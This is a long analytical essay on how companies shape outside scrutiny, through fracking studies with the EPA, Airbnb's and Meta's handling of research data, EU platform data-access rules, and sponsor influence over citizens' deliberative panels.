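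Chesapeake and the EPA first discussed a site in Louisiana. The company wanted the study to cover only the few weeks of fracking. According to Robert Puls, the EPA's lead scientist for the site, Chesapeake refused to allow a monitoring well on the gas well's pad or another one farther away. Groundwater there may move only a few inches a year. At three inches a year, a contaminant would take 40 years to travel ten feet, so a distant monitoring well would find nothing even if the gas well leaked. Chesapeake then started drilling before they had agreed on terms, so the EPA lost its chance to take a baseline.

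At the next site, in Oklahoma, the EPA gave way to Chesapeake. It agreed to install monitoring wells only after the company had drilled the gas well, and to put none of them close to it. The study would therefore have missed any harm from the drilling. This was a serious omission because state officials in Dimock, Pennsylvania, had already linked methane in the water of 18 homes to bad casing and cement in gas wells, as ProPublica reported.

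Range's involvement grew out of a legal dispute. In December 2010 the EPA ordered the company to deal with contaminated water at homes in Parker County, Texas, which the agency blamed on one of Range's gas wells. Range denied responsibility, and the state's oil and gas regulator took its side. The company said it wouldn't join the national study while the order stood. In March 2012 the EPA withdrew the order, and Range promised to take part in the study and to test 20 water wells near its gas well.

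The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Response to Congressional Inquiry Regarding the EPA's Emergency Order* (2013) lists other reasons for the withdrawal. The court case was becoming expensive and risky, and the homeowner whose water most worried the agency had stopped using the well. But officials also cited Range's promise, so the company had used access to its land to bargain in an enforcement case. The EPA didn't review Range's sampling methods in advance and later found that the results lacked some required quality information.

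The environmental news site DeSmog described the terms for Range's part in the study, using documents that Greenpeace had obtained. According to the article, which Common Dreams republished, a confidential agreement provided that:

- the EPA would give three days' notice before its scientists visited the site;
- a company expert would accompany them at all times;
- Range would get early access to any results that showed possible contamination;
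- Range would have 30 days to review any draft report that used data from its sites;
- the agency would give Range copies of all its photographs and video.

The Inspector General found that the two sides still hadn't agreed on terms in August 2013, so this document may never have taken effect. Most of its terms are defensible, because a drilling site is dangerous and a company may spot a real mistake in a draft. They would have slowed the scientists down and given Range time to prepare a rebuttal, but they wouldn't have stopped anyone from finding contamination. Chesapeake's limits on where and when to sample were worse, because they could have produced a clean result at a leaking well.

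Neither study took place. A Range spokesman said of the EPA, "We just didn't hear back". The EPA said the two couldn't agree on access to the property. Chesapeake declined to comment to InsideClimate News. In its account of the study, the EPA says it found no site that met both the scientific criteria and the "business needs" of its potential partners.

DeSmog accused the companies of slowing the agency down. It reported that Chesapeake had edited the EPA's planning documents, encouraged by an official who wrote, "you guys are part of the team here". In October 2013 the company objected that the schedule left too little time to capture seasonal changes in the water. The objection was scientifically fair, and the EPA later said it needed at least a year of measurements both before and after. But Chesapeake's early start in Louisiana had already delayed the study.

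Puls believed that the industry sincerely wanted to collaborate but disagreed with the agency about what the study should cover. Chesapeake was also in turmoil, and by 2013 a shareholder revolt had removed much of its top management. President Obama was promoting natural gas while running for re-election, and former EPA officials told InsideClimate News that a public confrontation with the industry was out of the question. A legal right of entry would have strengthened the agency's position, but its leaders would still have had to be willing to use it.

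Two industry trade associations had earlier proposed a different kind of cooperation. They would hire the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, to carry out a study alongside the EPA's. They wanted to raise disputes about method while there was still time to fix problems. The agency declined because it wanted to give the public an independent analysis.

### Data from the companies

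Instead, the EPA ran five case studies in places where people had already reported contamination, along with laboratory tests and computer models. It also analysed spill records, information from nine oil and gas operators, and reports from the FracFocus website, according to EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing Study Research Approaches*.

Operators report the water and chemicals they used at each well on FracFocus. The Ground Water Protection Council, which represents state regulators, runs the site together with the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, which represents state governments. The EPA analysed more than 38,000 reports from 20 states. It knew that the record was incomplete, because some states had left reporting voluntary for part of the period, and that some reports contained errors.

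Companies could also leave out chemicals that they claimed were confidential. These trade-secret exemptions help prevent competitors from copying a firm's improved fluid. They also make contamination harder to detect, because investigators need to know which chemicals to test for, both before drilling and after a suspected leak. Secrecy can therefore weaken a baseline study even when the company gives scientists access.

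Operators withheld the identity of at least one chemical at more than 70 percent of the wells the EPA examined. A later study, which included reports up to April 2015, put the share at 92 percent. These figures count wells, so a well with one undisclosed chemical counts the same as a well with ten. Some companies gave the EPA confidential information directly, which kept it from their competitors but also from any homeowner who wanted to test their tap water.

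Trade secrets explain only part of what the agency didn't know. The agency identified 1,606 chemicals in fracking fluids or in the water that comes back up, but found toxicity values that met its standards for only 173. It noted that chemicals used in other industries often lack such values too.

Legal settlements hide further evidence. *EPA reverses course, highlights fracking contamination of drinking water* (Scheck and Tong, 2016) cites law professor Blake Watson, who found 111 lawsuits over fracking since 2008. The parties had settled 32 of them, nearly always with an agreement that barred the landowner from discussing the problem. A company may settle a weak claim to save legal costs, so a settlement doesn't prove pollution. But a confidential settlement also leaves researchers with one fewer case to investigate. The EPA complained about this as early as 1987.

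Companies had some of the missing baseline data because they had privately tested water before drilling. A 2012 Pennsylvania law made them liable for contamination, which gave them a strong reason to prove that any pollution predated their drilling. They began sending their test results to the state. Much like drug approval, the law put companies at a disadvantage if they lacked evidence.

The public still can't see those results. Privacy laws prevent the state from releasing data that would identify a landowner, and some landowners fear that proof of contamination would lower the value of their property. Susan Brantley, a geoscientist at Penn State, got permission to use the tests without the names, but removing the names takes a long time.

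### "Widespread, systemic impacts"

The EPA published a draft of its national study in June 2015. Scheck and Tong (2016), in *EPA's late changes to fracking study downplayed risk of polluted drinking water*, used internal documents to trace how its main message had changed over the previous six weeks. The final report changed the message again:

| Date | What the EPA wrote |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2015, internal draft | Fracking activities had "contaminated drinking water resources in a variety of documented cases", though the number was "quite low" |
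| 12 May 2015, internal draft | "We did not find evidence of widespread, systemic impacts" |
| 4 June 2015, news release | Fracking activities "have not led to widespread, systemic impacts" |
| December 2016, final report | Fracking activities "can impact drinking water resources under some circumstances" |

EPA's draft *Assessment of the Potential Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2015) was more careful than the news release. It explained that the small number of known cases might mean that harm was rare, but might also have other causes, including too little data from before and after fracking. Where the draft said the agency "did not find evidence," the news release said "have not led to," which is a claim about the water itself rather than the agency's search. The agency had dropped the studies that could best have supported that claim.

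A small number of known cases means little unless we know what share of cases come to light. American companies drilled and fracked at least 25,000 new wells a year between 2011 and 2014. Suppose that one well in a hundred contaminated somebody's water, and that investigators could confirm one case in fifty. With 25,000 new wells, there would be 250 new cases a year, and the EPA would know of five.

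The industry used the sentence to its advantage. Oil & Gas Journal ran the headline *EPA draft assessment finds no widespread harm to drinking water from fracturing* (2015). Within a day, a Pennsylvania industry group had compiled television reports that emphasised the lack of impact. The Maryland Petroleum Council cited the research as it pushed for fracking in that state, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) said the research could affect New York's ban. The Associated Press (2016) reported that environmentalists used the same draft to point to places where fracking had polluted water.

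Nobody has established who added the sentence. EPA officials met White House advisers on 4 May, eight days before it appeared, but Scheck and Tong found no proof that those advisers or the industry wrote it. Ken Kopocis, a former senior EPA official, defended the sentence, saying that scientists have to use some judgement when information is incomplete.

The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, asked the agency to define "widespread" and "systemic" and to support with numbers its claim that fracking had no widespread, systemic effects. Four of the board's 30 members, all with ties to the oil and gas industry, dissented from the criticism. The American Petroleum Institute (API) tried to supply the numbers in *Quantitative Support For EPA's Finding of No Widespread, Systemic Effects*, which cited studies from the main oil and gas regions.

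The EPA concluded that it couldn't support the sentence with numbers and removed it from the final report. Tom Burke, the agency's deputy administrator, said that scientists had made the decisions to include the sentence and to remove it. API called the reversal "beyond absurd", while the campaign group Clean Water Action said it confirmed that fracking threatened drinking water. The agency had documented effects on drinking water at every stage of the process, including contamination that made some household wells unusable. But removing the sentence didn't show that such harm was widespread, and the agency said it couldn't estimate how often it occurred nationally.

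### Pavillion

In Pavillion, Wyoming, the EPA collected its own evidence and then handed over the investigation. Residents had complained since about the 1990s that their water was black and tasted of chemicals. Starting in 2008, the agency tested water from more than 40 homes and drilled two deep wells. Water from those wells contained benzene, a carcinogen, at 50 times the safe level, along with several compounds that companies often use in fracking.

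In a 2011 draft, the EPA concluded that fracking fluid had mixed with the deep groundwater. It thought old waste pits had probably caused some of the pollution nearer the surface. The industry and state regulators attacked its methods and suggested that the EPA might have introduced some of the chemicals when it drilled and tested the deep wells. With only two of these wells, the agency had little evidence to rule that out. Companies had also been drilling in the area since 1960, so the agency couldn't compare its results with the water before drilling began.

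A peer review was supposed to settle the dispute, but the EPA kept extending the comment period. In June 2013, before the review took place, the EPA left the investigation to Wyoming. EnCana, the company whose wells were under suspicion, would fund the state's research. The agency said the state could resolve the matter faster. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the agency stood by its data but that "there is a difference between data and conclusions".

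Senior officials privately gave ProPublica other reasons: fierce pressure from the industry and its allies in Congress, a shortage of money, and the White House's wish for a balanced energy policy. Congress had cut the agency's budget by 17 percent the year before.

Wyoming finished its report in 2016 and concluded that fracking was unlikely to have affected the household wells. Dominic DiGiulio, who had left the EPA, and Rob Jackson of Stanford University found that fracking had a "clear impact" on drinking water in Pavillion. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the state concentrated on household wells and the EPA's disputed conclusion was about deeper water. Residents could have judged the state's answer better if independent reviewers had first finished assessing the EPA's draft, though EnCana's money doesn't make that answer wrong.

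### An inquiry paid for by the industry

In Britain, companies with a stake in fracking funded their own inquiry, the Task Force on Shale Gas. It began work in 2014, the same year as a separate public dialogue on fracking. The funders included the energy companies Cuadrilla, Centrica, Total and GDF Suez, the chemical company Dow and the engineering firm Weir. They had contributed £650,000 by October 2014, according to the entry *Task Force on Shale Gas* in Powerbase, a wiki run by campaigners against corporate lobbying. The public relations firm Edelman managed the secretariat.

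The Task Force described itself as independent and impartial, and promised never to represent its funders' views to the government or the media. Its chair, Lord Chris Smith, was responsible for keeping that promise. He had chaired the Environment Agency, one of the industry's regulators, until 2014. He reported to the funders on activities and progress every six months. The panel included a geologist, an energy researcher and a journalist, and one of its advisers had been the executive director of Greenpeace UK.

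In four reports published in 2015, the Task Force recommended that:

- the government create a new independent regulator for the industry;
- companies disclose all the chemicals they use, and independent monitors check the fracking;
- the industry receive no subsidies or tax breaks;
- the government spend all the tax revenue from shale gas on low-carbon energy;
- companies drill more exploratory wells.

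The ban on subsidies and tax breaks could have cost the funders money, and full disclosure went further than FracFocus required. The Task Force also warned that fracking could lower property prices. These are signs of independence. Powerbase, though critical of the industry, gives no example of a funder changing a finding.

Other conclusions suited the funders. The Task Force concluded that gas could replace coal while Britain moved to renewable energy. The industry's trade body welcomed the recommendations in the Task Force's first report, which included the new regulator. A stricter regulator might have helped the companies by making the public more willing to accept fracking. The government replied that existing agencies already did this work.

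Environmental campaigners objected that the Task Force accepted risks to health as long as somebody monitored them, and that it never said how much pollution was tolerable. They also argued that fracking would increase Britain's use of fossil fuels. These objections are mostly to the Task Force's judgements and don't show that its funding influenced them. A publicly funded panel might have made the same judgements.

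The call for exploratory drilling shows how much even an independent-minded panel depended on the industry. Nobody could confidently estimate what the industry would be worth without knowing how much gas Britain could recover, and the country would have to let the companies drill to find out.

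## How online platforms control the data and the question

An online platform keeps the records of what its users see and do on its own servers, so it can deny researchers access to them, much as a drilling company can keep scientists off its land. The platform's engineers can also change the product at any time without telling anyone outside the company, whereas a drilling company can't change the rock while scientists study it. Researchers who receive data from a platform may be studying a version of it that existed for only a few weeks.

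Outsiders can collect some evidence by scraping, which means using a program to copy the contents of public web pages. Scraping shows what people posted, but not how many others saw it or why the platform's software showed it to them. Some platforms used to give researchers free tools for collecting posts, but could withdraw those tools at any time. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

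### Airbnb's snapshot of New York

On 1 December 2015, the home-rental company Airbnb released data about its business in New York City. Regulators there worried that landlords were using the site to run illegal hotels, so it mattered how many homes belonged to hosts with several listings. Airbnb's figures, taken from a snapshot of its listings on 17 November, implied that only 10 percent of "entire home" listings belonged to hosts with more than one.

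Murray Cox, of the monitoring project Inside Airbnb, and the writer Tom Slee had each been scraping Airbnb's listings, so they could compare the snapshot with other dates. Their report, *How Airbnb's Data hid the Facts in New York City*, showed that the share had been close to 19 percent throughout 2015. It fell because Airbnb removed more than 1,000 entire-home listings just days before the snapshot. Two months later, the share had risen to 13 percent.

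A fairly small purge could change the share so much because removing some of a host's listings can also change how the remaining one is classified. Suppose a host has three flats on the site and Airbnb removes two. The third now belongs to a host with a single listing, so the count of flats held by multiple-listing hosts falls by three. Cox and Slee found that many commercial hosts stayed on the site and briefly looked like people letting their own home.

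Airbnb also announced that 95 percent of its entire-home hosts had only one listing, which Cox and Slee found was true for less than two weeks of the year. Even when true, the figure does not show what share of the homes belongs to hosts with several listings. If 95 hosts have one flat each and five have four each, 95 percent of hosts have a single listing, but the other five hold 20 of the 115 flats, or 17 percent.

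Airbnb admitted the removals in a February 2016 letter quoted in The Next Web's *Airbnb admits to purging “unfavorable” NYC listings before releasing its data report* (2016). In November it had taken down roughly 1,500 of its more than 37,000 New York listings, affecting 622 hosts. Its count of removed listings is higher than Cox and Slee's, probably because they counted only entire homes. Airbnb said it removed the listings because they "appeared to be controlled by commercial operators" and didn't fit its vision for its community. It added that 94 percent of its hosts in the city still had a single listing.

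That reason has some support, since regulators had been complaining about these hosts and the share didn't climb all the way back to 19 percent. Cox and Slee found no similar purge in any other city and concluded that it was a public relations exercise, though a company that wanted to satisfy New York's regulators might also have started there. Airbnb's use of the snapshot is much harder to defend. The company presented 17 November as a typical day, and a one-off drop as a trend, without mentioning the purge. Officials who had only Airbnb's data could have been misled even if they had checked every calculation.

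### Facebook's missing users

Researchers caught Airbnb by scraping its listings, which anyone can view. They can't do the same for Facebook's news feed from outside the company, because each user sees a different one, so they have depended on the data Facebook gives them.

In February 2020 Facebook gave a dataset to academics working with Social Science One, a research consortium. It covered every web link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since the start of 2017, with counts of how often people saw, clicked and shared each link. Researchers used it to study the spread of false news. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a press report in which Gary King, the Harvard professor who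 co-chaired the consortium, said that dozens of papers had relied on the data.

According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he noticed that the dataset didn't match Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report". Facebook had published that report only in August, so for a year and a half researchers hadn't had even those figures to check the dataset against.

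The mistake had made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected figures. They compared them with the browsing of a representative panel measured by the research firm Nielsen. For December 2018 they estimated:

| Data | Fake news as a share of clicks on Facebook |
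|---|---|
| Facebook's dataset, as first released | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting all links | 2.5% |

The users whom Facebook had left out clicked on fake news much less often than the rest. The error hurt the company's reputation, so it was probably an accident, as Facebook said. The table also shows that the error distorted the data less than the rule that a link needed 100 public shares to be included, which Facebook had disclosed from the start. False stories tend to get more public shares than true ones seen by the same number of people, so the rule inflated the share of fake news almost threefold even in the corrected data. Without something like the Nielsen panel for comparison, a reader who knew the rule could still badly underestimate its effect.

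### Independence by permission

Facebook tried a closer form of cooperation for the 2020 US election, announcing that its researchers and outside academics would jointly study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes and behaviour (Facebook, 2020). Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose 15 other researchers. In the experiments, some users stopped using the platforms for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm.

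The partners also had a rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He described the arrangement when Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him:

- Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from it.
- The academics had the last word on the design of the studies, the methods and the wording of the papers.
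- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and wouldn't let the academics invent new versions of the feed to test.
- The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked the code, and could watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project shouldn't be a model for others because it was "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted him on the findings and said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

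The academics' main difficulty was knowing what to ask for. Former Meta employees told the rapporteur that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the lead researchers on a paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the paper, one of them expressed regret about the missing data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done something with network data, since another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. The exchange may have reflected a misunderstanding. The rapporteur found Meta's researchers eager to help with methods, but less forthcoming about what data existed.

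Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told the rapporteur were the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't ruined politics. But experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, so the academics had their own good reasons to agree. A team that wanted to avoid suspicion about the order could have held back the first papers until some of the others were ready, though this would have delayed publication.

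Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, read the four papers as more evidence against the idea that the company's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The rapporteur answered that no serious researcher had claimed they did. *Science*, which published some of the papers, objected to Clegg's interpretation too. The experiments lasted about three months in the middle of an election campaign, probably the hardest time to make anyone less partisan, so they provide little evidence about what years of using Facebook might do.

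### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

One of the four papers has since run into a problem because a platform can change its feed during a study, whereas a drug company can't alter pills after patients have taken them home. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook users on a chronological feed with users on the normal one. Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the normal feed than of the chronological one, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

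But partway through, Meta made emergency changes to the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these "break-glass" changes, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. Using a different dataset from Meta, they find that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24 percent from election day, 3 November, until the following March. They argue that a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit may have come from these temporary measures.

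A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes affected the result. On a scale where the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the normal feed's share was 59, a gap of 41 percent. The calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, applied from election day until the experiment ended, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the changes, the normal feed would have averaged about 68, and the gap would have been 32 percent. On these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller than the paper reported.

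The calculation could be off in either direction. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of their comparison with the feed as it ran that autumn, but it doesn't help a reader who assumed Facebook ran the same feed the rest of the time.

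Meta had an obvious public reason to make the changes, and there is no sign that it made them to improve the study's results. But the academics had registered their plans in advance, while Facebook had no duty to register changes to its algorithm, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 took effect. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knew it was being studied could change its algorithm to look better. A dated log of major changes would make that much harder to hide, and would have let Guess and colleagues analyse the weeks before and after the changes separately.

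### Meta's question to its Oversight Board

A company that asks for advice can also influence the answer by narrowing the question. If a council asks a panel which of two routes a new road should take, the panel may give excellent advice without discussing whether the town needs the road. Meta chooses what to ask members of the public in its Community Forums. It also chooses what to ask its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts it set up to review its content decisions.

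In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system it adapted from X. Users write notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

That November the Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on expanding Community Notes abroad. Meta asked what it should consider when deciding which countries to leave out, and how to weigh those considerations. It asked the Board not to address the product's general design or the workings of the algorithm. It also did not ask whether Community Notes worked better than fact-checking.

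Two outside researchers advised the Board to decline to give an opinion until Meta released much more information. They argued that nobody could say where the system would be safe without examining how it worked, and that Meta might later use the Board's opinion as an endorsement. By then, Meta had been running the system in the United States for about nine months without publishing any useful data on it. X, by contrast, publishes its notes, ratings and code, but it doesn't record which country its contributors live in, so even its data were of little help in judging which countries Meta's system would be safe in.

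Meta said it wanted general principles because the product was at an early stage and it had only "limited data from the U.S. beta rollout". It also said it planned to publish data comparable to X's. Its explanation has some merit, since a company that seeks advice before it expands has more room to act on it than one that asks afterwards, and an advisory body can't examine everything.

Narrowing a question does the most harm when the answer depends on the part left out, as it did here. The algorithm infers who usually disagrees with whom purely from how they have rated earlier notes. An expert told the Board that in a country divided between liberals and conservatives, it might instead pick up a split between fans and critics of a football star. It would then treat agreement between those two groups as a sign that a note was balanced. Whether this happens in a given country depends on both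 the algorithm and the country.

In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Oversight Board said that Meta had given it only high-level figures, in confidence. These included the number of contributors, the number of notes written and published, and the average time contributors took to reach consensus. The Board said it therefore couldn't offer any empirical analysis of the programme's "successes, failures or impact". It relied mainly on research about X instead, and warned that the two companies' platforms differ in size, users and the way posts spread. In one study of X, only 8.3 percent of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours.

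The Board criticised the product despite the narrow question. It expressed "serious doubts" that Community Notes could do much about misinformation linked to harm, because so few notes appear and they appear so late. It advised Meta to keep the system out of countries in crisis or conflict and, at first, out of those with repressive governments or a history of organised disinformation. But it neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, and it gave no view on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers.

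The Board's choice to answer was reasonable. Refusing might have put more pressure on Meta to release its data, but it would also have left the company to expand Community Notes without any advice. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, whose authors had given evidence to the Board, praised the opinion as a real check on Meta's power but noted that Meta didn't have to follow it.

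The Board had asked Meta to share, every six months, its criteria for choosing countries and evidence of how it applied them. In its *Community Notes PAO*, a page updated in June 2026, Meta said it was implementing this request "in part". It intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider" and to discuss what its reports should contain. Meta therefore still decides how much evidence the Board will get.

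### A legal right to platform data

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that they don't depend on the platforms' permission. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people a month, to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as harm to elections, children or public health. Article 40 requires them to give researchers data for studying those risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

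Article 40 offers two routes. For data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read, researchers apply directly to the platform. For anything else they have to go through a national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the second route for platforms based in Ireland, where that regulator has the final say and where most of the large ones have their European base:

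1. The researchers apply to the Irish regulator, or to the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
2. They have to show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure.
3. They also have to show that they need the particular data to study a risk covered by the Act, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
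4. If the Irish regulator is satisfied, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

The platform can then ask for the request to be amended, and the dispute may go to mediation, as the law firm Matheson explains.

The public route has worked unevenly. Bruns, a media scholar who blogs about conferences, describes tracking which found that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Platforms also disagree about what counts as public, and some application forms ask for more than the Act requires. The European Commission has started to enforce this part of the law. It says it has accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, opened several other proceedings, and fined X in its first decision that a company had broken the Act.

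The other route, for non-public data, opened on 28 October 2025. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved a single application, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). One team had applied for TikTok data on the day the route opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work. On 19 February 2026, the team learned that its application had failed on five of the seven criteria, according to *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026). Among other things, it hadn't sufficiently proved its independence from commercial interests or the security of its data handling.

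The platforms are not solely to blame, since a regulator turned down the TikTok request. Regulators have good reason to be strict, because records of what people read and click are sensitive and a leak could do real harm. Some of the failures may also be temporary, as researchers learn what the forms require. But nearly four months is a long time to wait for a refusal when a platform can change its feed overnight.

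Even with a smoother procedure, researchers would have to show that they need specific data without being able to see what a platform holds. The academics in the 2020 election project had the same problem. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the catalogues published so far underdeveloped and highly superficial. Better catalogues would probably help researchers as much as faster decisions would.

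If regulators begin to approve requests, researchers might get some of what the earlier cases lacked. They have already asked for data on the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features, and they could ask for a record of changes to an algorithm. They still couldn't experiment by altering users' feeds, as the 2020 project did, because Article 40 gives them a right to data but not to control of the platform's systems. In August 2026 the Commission widened the range of companies they can ask by adding Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list. It listed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems.

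## Briefing materials for citizens' panels, from shale gas to AI agents

A company that sponsors a citizens' panel can narrow the question, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. It may also influence most of what the members learn about the subject, because they usually have just a weekend, a briefing document and a few experts to question.

Several technology companies have sponsored panels that use Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed in the late 1980s. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. The aim is to find out what people think once they have considered an issue properly, which an ordinary opinion poll can't show. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according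 to the news site Democracy Technologies.

### Where a sponsor can influence the result

Suppose a bank sponsors a panel on its new AI agent, a program that can pay bills and move money for a customer. The bank could influence the result at every step without telling anyone anything false:

1. The bank pays for the panel, and chooses who runs it and in which country.
2. It sets the question. It might ask how often the agent should seek approval, and not whether the agent should have access to savings at all.
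3. Somebody drafts the briefing. The draft could spend four pages on the time customers save and one line on mistaken payments.
4. Outside advisers vet the draft. They can correct the balance, but they can't add the number of mistaken payments if only the bank knows it.
5. Somebody chooses the experts who answer the members' questions. Experts who also vetted the briefing may overlook the same gaps twice.
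6. The members discuss a list of proposals, and a moderator keeps them to it. They may never get to an idea that isn't on the list.
7. The members complete the final survey by choosing among the answers it offers. The bank can then publicise the results it likes best.

The usual safeguard against a slanted briefing is to have advisers vet it, but they start after somebody has decided what it will cover. An adviser who receives a 50-page draft will probably notice a wrong figure sooner than a missing subject. To judge how well the vetting worked, a reader would need the first draft and the advisers' comments as well as the final document.

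### The British government's shale gas dialogue

In February and March 2014, 71 people in Winchester, Northampton and Liverpool each attended two six-hour workshops on fracking. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), which had set up an office to help the shale gas industry develop, sponsored the workshops. Sciencewise, a government-funded centre for public dialogue about science, shared the cost, and the research company TNS BMRB ran them.

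TNS BMRB's *Public engagement with shale gas and oil* (2014) lists who checked the materials for its two workshops. An oversight group convened by DECC reviewed both sets. The first workshop's materials covered shale gas, its risks and its regulation. The researchers also showed these to Greenpeace, the Wildlife Trusts, the National Farmers' Union, the gas company iGas, a planning officer and two academic scientists, and incorporated their comments. The handouts quoted Greenpeace's attack on the government's plans to change property rights. This wider group didn't comment on the second workshop's materials, which included the industry's proposals for payments to communities near drilling sites.

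DECC wanted to know how the government and companies should consult people about drilling in their area. The first workshop covered whether Britain should drill at all, but only as background. The project didn't follow some recommendations from TNS BMRB's academic adviser, Jason Chilvers, because they fell outside its scope.

The participants raised the larger question anyway. One in Winchester called the policy "a fait accompli", and some wanted a national referendum. TNS BMRB reported both, so the narrow question did little to stop people from saying what they thought, but it meant that the government had never asked for their verdict and didn't have to respond to one.

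Small choices in the materials had large effects. The first workshop's presentation explained that DECC had granted drilling licences but didn't explicitly mention the public consultation that came before them. Some participants concluded there hadn't been one, and trusted the government less. In another exercise, participants discussed a list of bodies that might represent them. Many chose the parish council, the lowest tier of English local government, although most of England doesn't have one. TNS BMRB attributed this partly to the list, which offered few other kinds of council. Neither choice obviously served the sponsor, and the first hurt it, so a gap in a briefing doesn't prove that anyone meant to slant it.

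Most participants began with little knowledge and fairly neutral views, and many became more negative as the workshops went on. "The more I have learnt about it, the more I am against it," one said in Northampton. TNS BMRB blamed this partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. But participants also had reasonable grounds for concern, since shale gas is a fossil fuel and many of the figures they saw were estimates. Most also doubted that it would lower their bills, largely because they thought poorly of energy companies.

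The dialogue shows that a sponsor with a clear interest doesn't always get the answer it wants. It can't show how much the materials changed participants' minds, because it involved 71 people, had no control group and used a sample that wasn't meant to represent the country.

### Whom the participants trusted

Participants most trusted independent scientists, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. They were divided about DECC. Younger and less politically engaged people tended to see the department as a knowledgeable source somewhat removed from politics, while older and more engaged people saw it as part of a government that had already made up its mind.

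Participants wanted to question drilling companies face to face, but didn't want them to be the only source of information. They also wanted the companies to pay for local consultations, and didn't think this would compromise the consultations' independence. One participant in Liverpool imagined telling the companies, "you're not invited but you're paying for all this". Participants suggested that a third party such as the Royal Society, or a panel of residents and technical experts, compile the information. Companies would then pay for the briefing without controlling it, which is the main requirement for a company-sponsored panel.

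A sponsor can also influence what happens after the discussion. According to the annexes of TNS (2014), the oversight group saw a draft of the report before publication. The report advises officials to design activities that inform and empower people "without driving negative views", which is a strange goal if the negative views are well founded. Drill or Drop's *Government commitment to shale gas reduces confidence in decision making* (2014) noted that the report came out in December, nine months after the last workshop and on the day of the Chancellor's Autumn Statement. Budget news may have drawn attention away from it, though nothing shows that DECC chose the date for that reason.

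DECC did publish the unwelcome findings, including the one in that headline. Sciencewise also commissioned an independent evaluation. The evaluators watched the workshops, gave questionnaires to all 71 participants and interviewed eight people from DECC, Sciencewise and the oversight group.

### Meta's forums

Meta calls its panels Community Forums. In December 2022 it sponsored one on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, worked on it with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy.

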